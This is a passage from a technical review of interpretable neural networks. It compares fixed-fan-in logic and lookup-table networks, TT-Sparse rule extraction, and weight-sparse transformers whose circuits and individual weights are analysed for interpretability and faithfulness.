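The methods so far train a neuron on many inputs and then remove most of them. Suppose a neuron learns "at least 5 of these 9 symptoms". No rule using only two of the symptoms approximates this well, so a neuron pruned to two inputs has to learn a different rule in the retraining time the schedule allows. The alternative is to give every neuron only k inputs from the first training step. The neuron then never learns a rule that later pruning would disrupt, and its truth table stays short throughout training.

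Fixing the fan-in before training makes it much harder to choose the inputs. With 100 candidate inputs and a fan-in of k = 3, a neuron has 161,700 possible sets of inputs, and at the start of training nobody knows which inputs matter. The main designs differ in their method for choosing them.

### Wiring by chance or by position

The simplest way to fix the fan-in before training is to choose each neuron's inputs at random. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) introduced networks in which every neuron is a logic gate with two inputs, which are drawn at random from the previous layer before training and never changed. Training selects only which of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs each neuron computes.

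Gradient descent can't be applied directly to a discrete choice among 16 gates, so the method blends them. It extends each gate to inputs between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each neuron has 16 adjustable numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The neuron outputs the average of the 16 gate results, weighted by those probabilities. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, AND gives 0.4 and OR gives 0.9, so a neuron that is 75% AND and 25% OR outputs 0.525. After training, each neuron keeps only its most probable gate.

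The finished network is a logic circuit, so its rules match it exactly. Rounding each blend of gates to a single gate can still make the circuit less accurate.

A follow-up, *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), also kept its connections fixed during training. According to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), the follow-up's developers maintained that random wiring does not degrade performance. That may well be true of very wide networks, where some gates are bound to receive useful pairs of inputs. It is less plausible for a network small enough to read, because 64 concepts form 2,016 pairs and a layer of 20 gates covers at most 1% of them.

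A fan-in of 2 also forces the network to be deep, since using all 64 concepts takes at least six layers. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that the usual aid to training deep networks, adding an earlier layer's output to a later one's, doesn't work for gates with exactly two on/off inputs. It instead proposes a fixed wiring pattern that keeps a path through the hidden layers and gives every gate direct access to the original inputs.

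Choosing among all possible gates is practical only for tiny fan-ins, since there are 256 Boolean functions of three inputs and 65,536 of four. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) allow up to nine inputs by training weights and listing the truth table afterwards, which takes only 512 rows for nine inputs. Their truth-table network (TTnet) uses filters, small units that slide along the data and process one patch of neighbouring inputs at a time.

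Suppose the columns of a data set are "male", "university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK". A four-input filter covers the first four columns and then the last four. If it computes "the fourth input and none of the first three", it produces one rule about people born in the US and another about people born in the UK. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, but the order of columns in a table is often arbitrary, and the filter never covers two columns at once if they are too far apart.

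TTnet's rules are exact but long. On the Adult income data, a compact version of TTnet was 84.2% accurate with a total rule size of 673. A generalised linear rule model, which adds up weighted rules without a neural network, was 85.2% accurate with a size of 23. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model offers a better trade-off. TTnet scales better, though. It handled a genetic data set with 23,689 features on which the linear model failed to converge, but it produced 9,472 rules, far too many to read.

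In *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021) force every hidden neuron to be an AND. This avoids truth tables, so they don't need to limit fan-in.

### Learning the wiring

Several later designs keep the fan-in fixed but learn which inputs to use. Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, apply the blending trick to connections as well as gates. During training, each of a gate's two inputs is a blend of the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer, with its own set of weights. Training alternates between learning the gates and learning the connections, with the other held fixed each time. On 20 classification tasks, the resulting networks were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks or better.

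The drawback is that each slot needs a weight for every candidate. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reduces the number of weights by giving each slot a limited pool of candidates. *LILogic Net* (2025) also learns gates and connections together, and compares several wiring strategies.

A lookup-table network replaces the gate with a stored table of 2^k adjustable entries, one for each combination of its k inputs. This allows larger fan-ins than choosing among gates, and each table can hold any Boolean function of its inputs. But removing an input is harder than in a neuron with weights, where only one weight has to reach zero, because the half of the table for "input on" must first become identical to the half for "input off".

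### Tests of fixed wiring on chips

Engineers who put neural networks on field-programmable gate arrays have compared random, learned and pruned wiring directly. These chips consist largely of small lookup tables whose contents the user can set. If a neuron has few enough inputs, its whole truth table fits into these, and the chip can look up its output in nanoseconds without any arithmetic. Inputs often have several bits, and a neuron with F inputs of β bits each needs a truth table with 2^(βF) rows.

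Rule extraction faces the same limit. In an example with two-bit signals from *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization* (Lou, Wu and Leong, 2026), raising the fan-in from 6 to 10 improved accuracy on handwritten digits from 93.8% to 96.1%, but made each table 256 times as long, too large for the chip. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) notes that leaving some rows unspecified saves space but doesn't remove the limit on the number of inputs.

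Akhauri (2019), in *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, compared three ways of training a network so that every neuron ends with the same fan-in. The first kept the same random connections throughout training. The second repeatedly dropped weak connections and regrew others. The third started with all connections and alternated pruning with retraining, using a quota for each neuron, as Ciravegna and colleagues do. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits for three network designs.

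| Network | Random and fixed | Dropped and regrown | Pruned iteratively |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.32% | 97.68% | 97.78% |
| B | 97.12% | 97.39% | 97.75% |
| C | 96.58% | 97.22% | 97.63% |

On images, iterative pruning was more accurate than random wiring in every comparison, and in network C it made almost a third fewer errors. Akhauri suggests that random wiring suits images badly because it ignores their structure. On a second task, using a few measurements to identify the particles that produced jets in a collider, pruning was slightly better in two networks and slightly worse in the third. Networks also took about ten times as long to train with pruning, so Akhauri recommends random wiring for trying out designs and pruning for the final network.

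Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *NullaNet Tiny* (Nazemi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2021) pruned each neuron to a small fan-in on the jet task and beat the fixed wiring of *LogicNets* (2020) by 1.55 to 1.85 percentage points on the same three architectures. Part of that gain may come from different activation functions. *Logic Shrinkage* (2021) started with a network of larger lookup tables and removed some of their inputs. The resulting network had an error rate of 15.18%, lower than that of any rival design with two-input tables.

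Lou and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method, SparseLUT, starts with all connections. For the first 240 of 300 epochs, it slowly weakens the smallest connections of any neuron that has more than the target number, and adds random new ones to any neuron that has fewer. It enforces the target strictly only in the last 60 epochs. It then discards the weights and trains a new network with the same wiring, fixed from the start. The table shows the results for networks of ordinary neurons.

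| Data set | Fan-in | Random wiring | SparseLUT wiring | All connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 93.76% | 95.89% | 98.55% |
| Particle jets | 4 | 71.65% | 72.10% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6 | 38.83% | 40.99% | 60.95% |

Lou and colleagues also tested a method that rewires neurons during training but keeps the fan-in fixed. It improved on random wiring by less than SparseLUT did, and for some networks the gain was within the range of random variation. They attribute SparseLUT's advantage to exploring more wirings early in training.

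These studies measured accuracy and chip area, and nobody tried to read the rules. They do show that holding the fan-in at k from the first step isn't enough, because iterative pruning usually gives a better network than random wiring does at the same size.

### How TT-Sparse selects inputs

TT-Sparse (Soegeng and colleagues) comes from the same research group as TTnet, but it learns which inputs to connect to each neuron instead of using neighbouring ones. Each neuron has two numbers for every candidate input: a connection score, which determines whether the neuron uses the input, and a logic weight, which determines how.

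Separate scores are useful because a small weight can be essential to a rule. The neuron that computes "x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)" has weights of 5, 2 and 2. The weights on x₂ and x₃ have to be small, since otherwise either input alone would switch the neuron on, so magnitude pruning would remove them first.

When the neuron computes its output, it uses only the k inputs with the highest scores, and a step function turns their weighted total into 0 or 1. This hard selection gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in a score usually leaves the top k unchanged. For the training update, TT-Sparse therefore replaces "in" or "out" with a share between 0 and 1:

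πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

Here sᵢ is the score of input i, σ is the sigmoid, and τ is a small positive constant called the temperature. The program finds the number c that makes the shares add up to exactly k, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The formula is the solution of an optimisation problem, namely to choose shares that add up to k and maximise

π₁s₁ + … + πₙsₙ + τ · (H(π₁) + … + H(πₙ))

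where H(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π) is largest when a share is 0.5. The first part favours the highest scores, and the second keeps the shares from jumping straight to 0 or 1.

Suppose four inputs have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. With τ = 1, c is −0.5 and the shares are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. With τ = 0.1, c is −5 and the shares are about 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, almost the same as the hard selection.

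At τ = 1, raising the third score by 0.1 raises that input's share by about 0.016 and lowers the other three shares by the same total. Training can therefore detect whether the neuron would do better with more of the third input, even though the neuron doesn't currently use it. If so, the score rises gradually until the third input replaces the second. TT-Sparse uses straight-through estimation for the step function at the neuron's output, so the update treats the step as if it had a slope.

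After training, TT-Sparse fixes the selected inputs and still applies iterative magnitude pruning, deleting weak connections and fine-tuning the remaining weights. But each neuron already has only k inputs, so pruning only has to trim those instead of cutting perhaps 100 inputs to a handful. A program then lists all 2^k rows of each neuron's truth table and shortens the rule with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, using don't-care rows.

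The neuron's inputs and output are always exactly 0 or 1, so its full truth table has no rounding error. This avoids the likely cause of the ψ-network's low fidelity, but the don't-care rows can still make the shortened rule differ from the neuron.

The last layer makes the final decision from a weighted sum of all the rule outputs and all the original inputs, so the model is more like a medical scorecard than a single logical statement. In one model for heart disease, a patient starts at −1.04, gains 0.97 for chest pain during exercise and 1.13 for a flat ST slope (a pattern in the electrocardiogram), and loses 0.83 for one type of chest pain. Of two longer rules, one adds 1.40 and the other subtracts 1.03. A patient with only the first two signs scores 1.06, which the sigmoid converts to a 74% probability of disease.

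### Results on 28 data sets

Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with other readable models on 14 classification tasks with two classes, 7 with more than two, and 7 regression tasks, where the model predicts a number. They measured classification performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They measured regression performance by R², the share of the variation that the model accounts for.

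TT-Sparse had the best average rank for AUC on the two-class tasks, 1.53 against 3.07 for RuleFit, a method that takes candidate rules from ensembles of decision trees. It also came first on all seven multi-class tasks. On regression, RuleFit was slightly ahead, with an average rank of 1.43 against 1.71. TT-Sparse sometimes matched TabM, a strong but uninterpretable model, as on the heart data, where its AUC was 0.931 against TabM's 0.924. It fell well behind on harder problems such as predicting bicycle rentals, where its R² was 0.70 against TabM's 0.95.

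The rules were often long. On 20 of the 28 data sets, the reported model had a complexity above 50, the limit that Soegeng and colleagues propose for readable rules. Smaller settings would give shorter rules but would presumably perform somewhat worse.

### The direct test against L1 and pruning

Soegeng and colleagues also tested whether ordinary sparsification could do as well. They trained networks of the same kind of neuron in three other ways and extracted the rules with the same program. The first method used an L1 penalty followed by iterative magnitude pruning until the tables were short enough to list. The second used an L1 penalty and kept only each neuron's k largest weights after training. The third used L0 gates. The team tried penalty strengths from 0 to 10 with five random starts, and report the best performance among the networks whose rules they could extract. C is complexity,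 the total number of literals, including single-input terms and the bias.

| Method | Heart AUC | C | Diabetes AUC | C | Yeast AUC | C | Abalone R² | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT-Sparse | 0.931 | 11 | 0.829 | 7 | 0.826 | 110 | 0.512 | 61 |
| L1 and iterative pruning | 0.902 | 155 | 0.676 | 17 | 0.798 | 96 | 0.152 | 3 |
| L1, then k largest weights | 0.904 | 321 | 0.716 | 20 | 0.812 | 133 | 0.152 | 4 |
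| L0 gates | 0.893 | 55 | 0.757 | 11 | 0.811 | 123 | about 0 | 1 |

TT-Sparse predicted best on all four data sets, and its rules were also the shortest on the heart and diabetes data. On the heart data, it predicted better with 11 literals than L1 and iterative pruning did with 155.

Soegeng and colleagues argue that a network without a limit on fan-in spreads its information over all available connections, and that pruning then destroys what the neurons have learned. The results fit this explanation, but TT-Sparse differs from its rivals in learning separate connection scores as well as in fixing k, and the scores could also explain the gain. The test has no version with k random inputs fixed from the start, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from fixing k.

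The chip experiments suggest that the choice of inputs matters most. SparseLUT lets neurons use many inputs early on, which should be harmful according to Soegeng and colleagues' argument, yet it does better than a method that holds the fan-in constant. The two findings are compatible if the harm comes from keeping weights a neuron learned with many inputs. SparseLUT discards those weights and retrains, while TT-Sparse considers every input during the update but never makes a neuron's output depend on more than k of them.

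The other two data sets are harder to judge. On yeast, L1 and iterative pruning gave shorter rules than TT-Sparse, 96 literals against 110, but a slightly lower AUC. On abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age, L1 and pruning gave a poor model with 3 literals and an R² of 0.152, while TT-Sparse gave a fair one with 61 literals. Models of equal size would make a more informative comparison. RuleFit reached an R² of 0.532 on abalone with 23 literals in the main benchmark, so a short rule set can do far better than 0.152. The L1 penalty may also have removed most of the direct links from the measurements to the final sum, in which case cutting inputs to the rule neurons isn't the only cause of the low score.

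The test is also small, with four data sets and one architecture. All its authors are affiliated with Implicant, which sells products based on TT-Sparse. They disclose this and have released their code, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence, especially since the result depends on how much effort goes into tuning the rival methods.

Finally, TT-Sparse has a single layer of rule neurons, so its results may not carry over to a ψ-network with several layers.

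### What fixing the fan-in gives up

Fixing the fan-in means choosing k before knowing how complicated the neurons' functions should be. *LogicNets* lists the large number of possible combinations of layers, neurons and fan-ins as one of its two main limitations. Pruning to a quota has the same problem, but a method that prunes until accuracy falls, like Setiono's, can leave five inputs on one neuron and one on another. TT-Sparse's final pruning can leave a neuron with fewer than k inputs, but k is still the maximum.

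A small fan-in does the most harm in the output layer. Akhauri found that limiting the inputs to the last layer seriously reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, and left that layer fully connected in most of the experiments. The final sum in TT-Sparse can likewise use every rule and every input. The ψ-network limits the inputs to all its neurons, including the output neuron, which makes the whole network a logic formula but may explain some of its difficulties.

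Like any single neuron with weights, a TT-Sparse neuron can't compute XOR. Soegeng and colleagues trained one such neuron on each of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, and it learned 40.6% of them exactly. A version with a small hidden network inside each neuron learned all 256. But the simpler neuron predicted better on 24 of 27 real data sets, so the restriction seems to do little harm on tables of ordinary measurements.

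On harder data, a small fan-in can greatly reduce accuracy, no matter how well the method chooses the inputs. On CIFAR-10, the networks with six inputs per neuron were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the fully connected one, and SparseLUT recovered only two of those points.

Fixing the fan-in also means training a new network, so it can't by itself explain an existing one. Setiono's pruning can start from a trained network and change it gradually. With a fixed fan-in, the new network has to be trained to imitate the old one, which is called distillation. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) applies distillation to networks of the kind that Yue and Jha introduced. The rules' fidelity to the original network still needs to be measured, as it does when TELL imitates a graph neural network.

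## Do fewer connections make language models easier to understand?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers contain ordinary neurons that process each token separately. For each token, all the layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers, called residual channels.

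We can't extract truth tables from a language model, because its neurons receive continuous values that have no names. But fewer connections per neuron could still help. To find out what a neuron responds to, a person has to follow its connections back towards the tokens, which is feasible with ten connections but not with thousands. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training models with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each, in the hope that this makes them easier to understand.

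In an ordinary (dense) model, the connections can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer and calculates how strongly each input token directly favours each possible next token. For the token "IN", the strongest direct connection is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The likely cause is superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has channels, so unrelated concepts end up connected. Other connections usually outweigh the misleading ones, but a person reading the weights can't easily tell which are which.

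### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix (the table of weights between two sets of units) and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

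A deleted connection can come back. Each step calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, and a connection returns if the update makes its weight larger than one of the weights that were kept. The pruning used for the ψ-network, by contrast, never restores a deleted connection.

Gao and colleagues set the number of connections directly, so they don't have to tune λ as they would with an L1 penalty. They also tried the L0 gates of Louizos, Welling and Kingma on a small language task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity and often switched off all the weights when the penalty was strong.

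The method limits the number of nonzero weights in a whole matrix rather than in each neuron. It also avoids deletions that would leave a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights. This minimum is meant to prevent dead neurons, which never become active, but Gao and colleagues found that it made predictions slightly worse and are unsure whether they would use it again.

The number of inputs to a neuron can therefore vary widely. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe a neuron with nine inputs in one of Gao and colleagues' models and another with 86 inputs in a similar model.

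### Circuit size as a measure

A circuit is the part of a model needed for a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable contains a set or a string.

They found each circuit by pruning the trained model again, this time removing nodes instead of weights. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node has an on/off switch, and an optimiser searches for settings that keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node always outputs its average value over the training data (mean ablation). The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

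Gao and colleagues then counted the edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training task of predicting code. When they instead removed only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model, it performed much worse on the task. By these tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

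Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, probably because the same number of connections was spread over more neurons.

### How one model closes a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One of the sparse models does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, which works as follows:

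1. The token that opens the string writes to residual channels that differ for single and double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, the type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the classifier's value to the last token.
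4. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single quote more likely.

An attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, and a softmax of their scores sets the weights. Suppose the detector gives the opening quote a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The quote then gets 94% of the weight. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, whatever words the string contains.

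The two neurons and two attention channels that the head uses have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that 41 is few enough for someone to trace this mechanism without choosing the task in advance. They also found that, on ordinary code, the node that carries the answer is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a clear example, and not every node follows such a clear pattern.

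### Harder tasks and graded signals

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this explanation is right, the model should wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed this error in the full, unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability made it too.

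The explanation correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs, which is better evidence than a small circuit alone. But the main components of this circuit have 283 edges, and the simplified account leaves out other components with another 1,217. A third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, has components with 100 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace either circuit without task-specific data. They picked these three tasks because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

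They also tested whether each node in a circuit could be restricted to two values, as booleanisation requires. This often worked, but not always. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. The results were noisy, but at a fixed model size, nodes were generally easier to convert to two values when the model had more nonzero weights. González and colleagues found something similar in much smaller networks, where pruning left neurons that needed more than one cut-off. Removing connections can therefore make a network's signals harder to turn into logic, even when it makes the wiring easier to follow.

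### Does pruning find the circuit the model uses?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though on one of three tasks the difference was smaller and one of the three sparse models showed no gain. Drori also found several signs that the circuits didn't match what the models were doing.

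One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after the same phrase about a girl. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned such a rule. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested how this can happen. Suppose that, after a boy's name, one node raises the score of "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, so they cancel out in the full model. If pruning deletes only the second node, the remaining circuit predicts "is", which the full model would not do.

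Pruning can also find the wrong rule for a sensible task. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the person named first. Drori pruned a model using only sentences that paired a boy with a girl, so the rule "use the opposite gender to the second name" gives the same answers. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those gave circuits that followed the wrong rule. The full model can't have relied on that rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Mirkes's election networks had the same problem, because several rules fitted the available examples.

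These results don't refute the quote-closing circuit. Drori replaced deleted nodes' outputs with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked their three circuits by hand. But the results show that a small circuit with a low task loss isn't enough evidence of fidelity. Drori blames the pruning algorithm for this, not sparse training. The commenter proposes a stricter test, in which the circuit must still work when an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on.

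Yan, Huang and colleagues had mixed results with the necessity test in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). They trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of the tasks, removing the circuit barely harmed performance or even improved it. But their model kept about 32% of its weights, so it was far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

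### Can single weights be explained?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid choosing a task by studying one weight at a time over ordinary text. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python conditions that might describe when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best condition was that the current token is "import" or "from".

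Two checks determine whether a condition is good enough. Let D be the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Let R be the rise that remains when the weight is restored only where the condition is true, and R′ the rise that remains when it is restored only where the condition is false. Then

recovery = 1 − R/D

inverse = 1 − R′/D

Recovery must be at least 0.75, so that the condition covers most of the places where the weight matters. The inverse must be at most 0.25, so that the weight matters little elsewhere. If D is 0.0010, R is 0.0001 and R′ is 0.0009, recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1, so the condition passes both checks. The condition must also be true of at most half the tokens, because one that is always true would pass both checks without explaining anything.

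The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

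A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The strictest test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's weights passed about six times as often as the dense model's. Part of the gap may exist because few single weights in a dense model have a large enough effect to measure reliably.

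Most of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model, and some of them may have roles that a short condition can't express. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when conditions could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight tokens before it. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

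A condition also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, these descriptions can add detail to a neuron's label. For example, the nine-input neuron responds to numbers, and its weights have separate conditions for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The main reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a chip either mostly multiplies by zero or uses slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the block-multiplying units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other circuits can do about 60 trillion. Training also requires calculating updates for the deleted weights, in case any need to be restored.

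Gao and colleagues think that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, though better software could narrow the gap, so they don't expect leading models to be trained this way. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists as a challenge. On more complex tasks, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

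### Explaining models that already exist

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' internal signals before each attention and MLP layer. They trained for accurate translation, and also so that a computation that starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other gives nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

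They tested the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In one, they took a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. After they translated this change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the other, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, which had a weaker effect on the dense model.

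These are preliminary results from two hand-picked channels. They suggest that the dense model has a matching signal, but not that it computes the signal in the same way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the attention in existing models sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting attention patterns matched the originals better than chance but only to a limited extent, so the training had partly reorganised the model's computation. A circuit found in such a sparse model may therefore explain the original poorly, even if it explains the sparse model well.

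Yan and colleagues start from the weights of a dense model instead. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, A and B, which adds a layer of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and fine-tuned the nonzero values. The loss was 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch. They also applied it to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

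Limiting how many neurons can be active at once, rather than how many connections each has, can also make neurons easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests this in a small story-writing model where only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 sampled neurons, then used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. However, each neuron can still read from all 256 residual channels, so a good description of when it is active doesn't make its inputs easy to trace.

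The circuits in dense models may also be sparser than they appear. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's signals as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. This is compatible with the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues measured between dense and weight-sparse models, because Arora and colleagues compared two ways of describing dense models.
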